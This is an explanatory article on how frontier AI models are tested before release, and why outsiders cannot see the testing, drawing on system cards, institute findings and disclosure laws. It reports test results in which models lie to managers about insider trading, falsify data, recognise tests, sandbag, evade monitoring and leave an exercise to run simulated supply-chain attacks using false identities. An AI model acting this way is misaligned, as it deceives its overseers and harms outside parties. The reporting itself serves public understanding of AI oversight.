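# Public Understanding of AI Model Testing: Opacity, Legitimacy and Explanation

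## How an AI model is tested before release

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release to customers or the public. The developer, the company that trains the model, does most of the testing, and outside organisations and government bodies do some. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge of the model. The developer considers their findings when deciding whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model. Most people, and most governments, cannot see how the testers chose their tests, what the results were or how much those results counted in the decision. People disagree about whether the public and governments should have access to this information.

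Testing concentrates on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. The basic unit of testing is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a defined task and a scoring method. Red teaming is less structured. People with relevant expertise try to bypass the model's safeguards or make it misbehave, and they follow up whatever looks promising. The developer then describes the tests, results and safeguards in a report called a system card, or a model card at some companies, which is usually published with the model.

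### From a chosen risk to a release decision

Before testing a model, someone must decide which harms to look for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists common candidates: knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and abilities in psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and acting without human control. The list depends on who draws it up. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) at first also tested for social bias. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a test in which a model gave career advice to a teenager who liked French and History. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told that they were less affluent. In February 2025 ministers removed bias from the institute's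 list, announcing in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on it.

Once testers have identified a risk, they build tasks to test for it. The simplest form is a set of questions. AISI found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. An agent evaluation is more demanding because the model gets a goal and some tools and has to plan its own steps. In one early demonstration by METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, an agent had to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the exercise. It researched the student well and drafted a plausible email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. A third design, the uplift study, compares what people can do with the model against what they can do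 with existing tools such as a search engine. Models have improved a great deal since those first trials. The Singapore document cites a 2025 finding that frontier models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols.

An ability test does not show whether a model would use the ability of its own accord. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), drawing on earlier work on evaluation, notes that a model that can complete a task may attempt it rarely or unreliably. Tests of tendency therefore put the model in a tempting situation. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had a model manage a share portfolio for a fictional company in trouble, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. AISI, which presented the work, added that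 a single staged example does not measure how likely such conduct is in real use.

The next step is elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, for example by rewriting the instructions, adding tools or training the model further on similar material. Developers may also supply a version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, since testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on model abilities, draws on Apollo Research's observation that models which fail with bare instructions and no tools often succeed with better support. On this view, a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation describes only a test set-up. At least one developer accepts this point and, in a safety framework passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*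 (2025), treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

A benchmark may also overstate what a model does in practice, for instance because the questions leaked into its training data, and uncertainty about a model does not prove that it has undetected dangers. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

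A simulated crime is much harder to score than a multiple-choice question. When AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits studied whether language models help novice hackers, the firm's experts divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks and judged the model's work on each against an expert's. They had no comparison group of people working without a model, so they concluded only that there may be a limited number of tasks on which a model makes a novice more capable.

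The developer then compares the score with a threshold, a level of ability or risk set in advance that should trigger extra safeguards or a delay. Developers set most thresholds themselves, in their published safety policies. Governments discussed thresholds for intolerable risk at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that public testing bodies could help define them. The comparison is not always conclusive. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported cases in which their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities. The developer must then decide whether to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

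If it does, the developer adds safeguards: more training to refuse, filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring of use, or a staged release that starts with a small group. Red teamers then attack these safeguards. In early work with the company Faculty AI, AISI found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. The developer decides about release after this testing, but some harms can occur before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that thieves can steal an unreleased model, that employees can misuse it, and that it may act against its developer's wishes during training or internal use. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before a model is widely used inside the company, at the latest. It still calls testing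 before release "likely a necessary measure".

### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur break into company networks. Its staff write 50 tasks, each a small piece of such an attack, and decide that the company must add safeguards before release if the model passes 30 or more. With plain instructions, the model passes 20. The team then spends a week on elicitation, giving the model better tools and letting it check its own work. The model now passes 31, so the company must add safeguards.

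| Set-up (invented) | Tasks passed, of 50 | Threshold | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 20 | 30 | No |
| A week of elicitation | 31 | 30 | Yes |
| A week of elicitation, two passed tasks swapped for two the model fails | 29 | 30 | No |
| A week of elicitation, higher threshold | 31 | 35 | No |

The model is the same in every row. The first two rows differ only in effort, and the one-week limit is arbitrary. A second week might add five more passes or none, and a criminal group might have months. The result in the third row depends on swapping two of the fifty tasks. Somebody with a different idea of what amateur hackers need, or with a launch date to meet, could make that swap without appearing to do anything improper. The threshold of 30 cannot be derived from the score. Whoever set it had to decide how much harm is acceptable by judging how much help to an attacker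 is too much.

The score also depends partly on chance. If the 50 tasks are drawn at random from a much larger stock, the standard error of the score, roughly the size of error to expect from random selection, is √(50 × 0.62 × 0.38), or about 3.4 tasks. Another 50 tasks from the same stock could easily have produced a score of 28 or 34.

The test still has value. A model that passed either 3 or 48 tasks after a week's effort would get the same verdict under almost any sensible set of choices. The choices decide the outcome when a model is near the threshold, which is also when the developer has the most at stake.

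### Who tests, and who has the last word

Developers' own teams have the fullest access to a model and can fix what they find, but they also have an obvious interest in the result. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify these evaluations.

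Developers also bring in external evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, usually without any legal duty to do so. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the terms of these arrangements by depth of access, information and time. With black-box access, a tester can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access reveals some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further. White-box access gives full access to the model and the best chance of finding an ability that ordinary questioning would miss. External evaluators often get only black-box access. They may also learn little about the developer's own results. In one case, METR received only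 an assurance from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

External evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so their attempts to draw out the model's capabilities stay shallow. Developers have reasons to limit access and time. Deep access can expose trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, supervising evaluators takes staff time, and the model may change so much during a month of testing that the version evaluated differs from the one released. The same researchers think technical controls and practices from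 other industries can probably contain the security and staffing problems.

Governments became involved in model testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten technology companies there and recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, out of an existing taskforce so that developers would not be "marking their own homework", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute the same year, and Japan, Canada and Singapore followed. Britain's institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards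 and Innovation (CAISI) that June, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less unchanged. In late September 2026 an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports, and by mid-October the press was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its research, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 2026.

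Testing institutes add independence from commercial pressure and, in some fields, knowledge that no company is allowed to hold. For example, testing whether a model could help to build a weapon may require secret information about weapons. However, the institutes' access to models depends largely on developers' consent. CAISSI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the US government up to 30 days with a frontier model before they share it with other "trusted partners", organisations that get access ahead of general release. The European Union's AI Office has more power because it can request information from developers and impose sanctions. Institutes also differ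 widely in budget and in how much of a model they can examine.

In Britain and the United States, developers decide whether to release their models. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) said from the start that its work was a "secondary check", that it was not a regulator and would not designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for release decisions. The American order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances for it. The bill he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency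 for 30 days, with a possible 30 more. Developers would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its own deadline.

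## Three reasons why outsiders cannot see into the testing

People use the phrase "black box" for both an AI model and the process by which a company decides to release it. A modern language model is a network of billions of numbers set by training, and its engineers can read every number but cannot fully explain why the model gave a particular answer. The release process includes meetings, unpublished results and judgements. People inside the company can know how that process went, but outsiders usually cannot.

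In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) describes three ways in which banks, credit raters and internet companies keep their decision processes closed. Real secrecy puts a barrier, such as a lock or a password, between the information and outsiders. Legal secrecy obliges people to keep information private, as bank employees must with customers' balances. Obfuscation buries the information, for example when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages. Pasquale calls the result opacity and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility", which implies that it can be fixed. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, called modern markets "unredeemably opaque", but Pasquale asks whether some financiers keep them that way to avoid regulation.

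Secrecy about a release decision is separate from the difficulty of interpreting a model. A company could publish the minutes of every meeting about a model that nobody understands, or hide its reasons for releasing a very simple program. The difficulty of interpreting neural networks therefore does not justify a closed release decision. It may even be a reason for an open one, because if tests are the main evidence about a system that nobody can interpret, people who cannot see the tests have little else to go on. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that people can rely on a medical diagnostic tool whose inner workings nobody can explain, if testing has shown that its results are reliable. They add that such validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, wants disclosure to cover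 pre-release testing as well as code. Publishing an algorithm's code may reveal that it uses a forbidden variable such as race, but the code may be too complex for observers to follow, and it will not show whether the algorithm relies on a stand-in for that variable.

### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine-learning algorithms, such as those that filter spam. Companies and governments deliberately keep some algorithms secret. Most people cannot follow an algorithm even when they can see it, because reading code is a specialist skill. And some algorithms combine so many factors, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even specialists cannot follow them from start to finish. Burrell was writing about algorithms. When her scheme is extended to model testing, outsiders are instead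 trying to see a test, its result and the decision that people based on it.

Deliberate secrecy is the reason that carries over most easily to AI testing. Developers keep many test questions, raw results and internal arguments to themselves, partly for security and commercial reasons. This can affect even the evaluators they invite in, as it did METR in its work with OpenAI. Selective publication is also a form of secrecy. Pasquale recalls how litigation revealed that drug companies had published their most positive studies and hidden others with serious safety implications. Someone reading a developer's published tests cannot tell from them whether less flattering ones exist.

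Published test results are still hard to understand without technical knowledge. A reader who has never heard of elicitation might mistake the lower score in the invented hacking test for the model's real ability, or suspect that somebody cheated to get the higher one. System cards add to the difficulty because they are long and technical. Even specialists may be able to assess only part of a test. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but perhaps not whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit it, and a machine-learning engineer may have the opposite problem.

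Complexity is the hardest of the three reasons to apply to testing, because it affects testers as well as outsiders. Testers may have full access and years of training and still not know what a result means. The evidence comes mainly from models that recognise tests and from faults in widely used benchmarks.

### Models that recognise a test

A test helps with a release decision only if the model would behave much the same in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways it could spoil a result. A model might behave well because it recognises a safety test, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Testers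 therefore cannot correct for the problem by assuming that every result is too favourable.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test in which the rate at which a model's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% after training meant to stop it from acting covertly. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, Anthropic reported a rise in expressed awareness from 20% to 80% over the course of training. The two companies used different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both sets of figures are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

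Li and colleagues asked models directly instead of relying on what they happen to mention. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI outscored that company's older ones. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. This relies on the untested assumption that the models answered honestly.

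The scores also depend on how the researchers ask. Questions that worked well on one model did little better than chance on another. The AI model that had taken part in a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. The researchers found that such biases can be larger than the differences between the models under study. Developers' own reports are also hard to compare because, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some measure what a model represents internally and others measure what it expresses or does. The same study found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. A reader comparing two system cards therefore cannot assume that the model with the lower figure is less aware of being tested.

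Researchers also disagree about how much this awareness matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are in a test. Li and colleagues, by contrast, cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to recognising a test changed safety-relevant behaviour. Both findings could be right, because what a model writes may be a poor guide to what it has recognised. Finding out how much awareness affects a particular model requires access to its internals, which external evaluators often lack.

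*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports, citing an Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment (roughly, whether it would act as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator had run the tests and had the expertise to interpret the results but still would not make a judgement, so publishing the results in full would not have helped anyone else interpret them.

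### Benchmarks that turned out to be faulty

Other doubts come from errors in the tests. Developers compare models using SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of programming tasks taken from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" by leaks into training data and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken.

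OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some tasks were too strict, and others were vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change records. If 30 tasks in every 100 rejected all correct answers, even a perfect programmer would score only 70%, so a threshold of 75% would never trigger safeguards. Copied solutions would instead raise the score of a model that could not have done the work. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

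Publishing the tasks let anyone examine them, and specialists eventually found the faults. But publication also makes contamination more likely, and it did not stop a leading developer from recommending a test five months before rejecting it. The 30% figure applies to only one coding benchmark. Private tests of biological or cyber abilities may have a higher or lower error rate, and outsiders have no way to check.

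### Which remedy fits which obstacle

| Why outsiders cannot see in | What would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | Publication, or inspection by an independent body | Readers may not understand what they receive |
| Lack of technical knowledge | Plain explanation, or a specialist who interprets the material | The public has to trust whoever explains it |
| Complexity | Better tests, repeated studies and wider safety margins | Experts may still disagree when the decision falls due |

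Real cases can be hard to assign to a single reason. Suppose that a developer publishes every result in a 300-page report that nobody outside the field can read. Readers may lack only the technical knowledge, in which case a good summary would help them, or the developer might have made the report long to obscure something. Pasquale describes financiers who responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated, and he thinks regulators should limit complexity when it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. An outsider cannot tell from the report alone whether it was badly written or deliberately obscure. One way to find out is to ask the company specific questions and see whether it answers them. Demanding a longer report would be a mistake in either case.

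Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking a test whose result is easy to understand. A government institute might use classified questions to test whether a model could help to build a weapon, and announce only that the model stayed below the threshold. A clearer announcement would not let outsiders check the result. Someone independent, with the necessary clearance, would have to examine the test and report on how well the institute carried it out. The report should also include how far below the threshold the model scored, since a model that passed 29 tasks and one that passed 3 would both be below a threshold of 30.

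The last case is an open test whose meaning experts dispute, like much of the work on evaluation awareness. Publishing and explaining the test will not settle the dispute, although an honest explanation would tell the public that it exists. More experiments might settle it, but perhaps not before the planned release date. The developer must then decide whether to release the model while the dispute is unresolved. If it goes ahead, it can explain why, even though it may be unable to explain the model's behaviour. If it withholds its reasons, the obstacle to public understanding is secrecy, however complex the model is.

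Removing one obstacle often exposes another, so a campaign for publication can succeed and leave most people no better informed. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise equating the ability to see a system with the ability to understand and govern it. One of the ten limitations of transparency they list is that openness may have no effect if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. Another is that a look inside captures only one moment of a system that keeps changing. They also note that people often learn how a complex system works by interacting with it, which a published description does not allow. An outside researcher who could rerun a test with different instructions would learn things about the result that they could not learn from the score alone.

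Ananny and Crawford present Pasquale as the best illustration of the case for transparency, but he is closer to their view than this suggests, since he calls transparency "an interim step on the road to intelligibility". Ananny and Crawford go further in doubting that looking inside a system can be enough, and recommend looking across it, at the people, institutions and software together. In model testing, that would mean asking who set the threshold, how long the evaluators had and who could have stopped the release. A list of test questions and scores doesn't include this information.

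## What developers and testing institutes publish

A model's system card is usually the fullest public account of its tests. Developers also publish launch announcements and, in some cases, periodic risk reports, and testing institutes release some of their own findings. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish part of this material. Developers publish much of the rest voluntarily.

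### GPT-6 Astra's system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing its flagship model. With its appendices, the card is roughly 40,000 words long, or nearly three hours' reading. It opens with a safety overview and a short account of the training, then covers use inside the company, harmful requests, attacks on the safeguards, health advice, factual errors, alignment, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and dangerous abilities.

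OpenAI also published the overview as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026). A lay reader can learn a good deal from its seven points. OpenAI explains that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company also admits that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol because its written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour. The page still uses some specialist terms, including "Pareto improvement" and "checkpoint encryption", which OpenAI does not define.

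The detailed results are easier to misread. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI uses an expert score of 80% as its threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as having crossed the threshold, but a journalist who quoted only the first figure would report that it had stayed below.

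OpenAI gives only an outline of how it set thresholds for three new tests of abilities that might help an expert design a novel biological threat. It acknowledges that setting these thresholds is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Its description of the tests does not give the range of the experts' answers, so readers cannot tell whether the experts broadly agreed. Astra fell clearly short of all three thresholds, so slightly different ones would not have changed the result. A later model might score close enough for any disagreement among the experts to matter.

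The card gives more detail about outside testers. Gray Swan, a security company, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% for Astra over 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research had three days for its tests and could see the model's reasoning during two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had little time and because the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting.

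AISI gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated. Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and its methods included inventing false identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and AISI could not say how much this explained its behaviour.

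None of the seven points in the overview mentions AISI's finding. A reader who stopped there would learn that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, but not that a government tester had seen it leave that scope in about one run in eight. Both statements can be true, because the first is a comparison with an older model, but they give very different impressions of how safe Astra is.

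OpenAI only briefly explains why it released Astra, a model it finds harder to monitor. It writes that it is confident in the release because Astra respects safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In one comparison, it reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious instances of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by the older model. It also promises not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. It does not state the limit, so outsiders cannot check whether the next model exceeds it.

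OpenAI has also changed the card since September 3. On September 9, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 22, it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. A dated log at the top of the card lists these changes, but someone relying on a news story from release week would miss them.

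### What "externally tested" can mean

Anthropic's cards are longer, and the contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 goes up to page 210. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". The extra detail is useful to specialists like him, but a lay reader may find a short card less daunting.

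Anthropic writes in the Fable and Mythos card that it ran most of the tests in-house, and that outside evaluators contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions. Their contribution does not imply that they approve the release or have examined the whole model.

The phrase "external evaluators" can leave out much about the terms of testing, as the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 shows. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, had tested the model before release. METR (2026) reported that it had access for 10 business days and received no payment. The EU code treats twice that much time as appropriate for most evaluations. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

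METR also looked only at whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify that the company had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic's statement to customers was accurate, but many of them would probably picture something closer to a general safety inspection. METR's note on its independence prevents that misunderstanding for people who read it.

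Launch pages are also more selective than system cards. Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5 reported that the model had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated alignment audit. But the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that when the company tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the additional safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

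System cards normally appear when a model is released, so they are of little help with models a company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly fills this gap with notes on unreleased models and an assessment of the risks from internal use. Anthropic redacted parts of the report and included a section on the scope of the redactions. The contents list refers to one of the models only as "Model 2".

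### How complete the record is

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. This third edition of the index scores companies out of 100, using a published list of indicators and what a company must disclose to satisfy each one. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, its abilities and risks, and its distribution and use.

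The researchers asked 23 companies for a transparency report and scored 13 of them. Anthropic and five others did not provide one, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, but people reviewed everything the agents found. The companies could then clarify their practices. The average score was just under 41.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
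| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result shows that a commercial company can meet nearly all of the criteria, although IBM's models are not among the most capable and it may have fewer dangerous details to protect. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers with middling scores want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

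The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers revised the indicators and added companies, including the low-scoring xAI. Among companies that were also in the 2024 edition, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, though the revised indicators affect these comparisons too. Clearer evidence of a decline in transparency comes from companies that stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

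A company can have a low total and still say a lot about its tests, because about a third of the indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs. Companies tended to publish extensive evaluations, but often gave too little detail about their methods for others to reproduce the results. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or exposure to leaked test material, the problem that undermined SWE-bench Verified.

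The index measures what companies disclose, not whether the public understands it. The indicators for the first two editions did include whether developers described risks in terms that lay people could follow, and whether they explained how they made release decisions. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so some of the difference between two companies' scores may reflect how much time their staff spent on the index.

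### Missing and late cards

In 2025 several developers released important models before publishing a card, or without one. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. Outsiders could test these models after release, but for a time they had no proper account of what the developer had found. Companies could also decide for themselves when they owed the public a card, by labelling a model "experimental" or "not frontier".

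California now requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both appeared on launch day. Some models do not get their own card. OpenAI, for example, documented GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix it added to the Astra card on 22 September.

### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes research papers, software that others can use to run evaluations, and some results for named models. In late 2024, for instance, it released joint reports with its American counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models but described general trends rather than rating individual products. The report is more useful to a minister who wants to know how quickly cyber abilities are improving than to somebody deciding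 whether to trust a particular model.

In its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It would publish a selection of results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public therefore cannot tell whether the institute found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish or never tested the model.

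Some of AISI's findings first appear in a developer's document. In the Astra card, OpenAI printed AISI's "key findings" along with their limitations. AISI had not finished testing whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. OpenAI deserves credit for printing these caveats and for including the simulated attacks. But the section on those attacks includes no note like METR's on who could edit the text.

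AISI can also publish separately. On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, it reported that Astra had completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The 12% in the system card may come from a different set-up, so the difference does not show that either document is wrong. A report published after a launch can inform users and future decisions, but it comes too late for a public debate about whether to launch.

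The agreements behind this work are only partly public. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are broad, non-binding statements about cooperation that do not specify how many days AISI gets with each model, which version it receives or whether the developer can object to publication. METR published two paragraphs about its terms for Opus 5.5, which give more detail than the memoranda.

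### What the law requires

Disclosure laws differ most in whether an official receives the full document.

| Jurisdiction | Who sees the full document | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, under the code of practice | The AI Office | A summary, where the code calls for one |
| California, under SB 53 | The developer, which must keep an unredacted copy | A safety framework and a report for each new model, with redactions |
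| New York, under the RAISE Act from 2027 | Mainly the developer, broadly as in California | Information about safety practices, with redactions |

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary code of practice offers them one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory must normally send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report covers the risks the company considered, its tests and safeguards, any reports by independent evaluators, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. System cards often include little about those reasons, so European officials may learn much more than the public about why a company released a model.

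The public gets at most a summary, which signatories must publish only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale. Signatories may remove details that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office must protect confidential information, so it cannot simply publish the full reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The study was done too early to show how the code affects reporting on tests.

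California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can meet this second requirement if it contains the required information. "Catastrophic" covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a company could comply without reporting its tests for social bias or poor health advice.

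Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No state official routinely receives that version. California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of the companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, as well as reports of serious incidents. These are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but would often need a complaint or a whistleblower to know that something was missing.

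New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a company's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish information about their safety practices and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and publish an annual report.

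## The unpublished United States review of AI models in 2026

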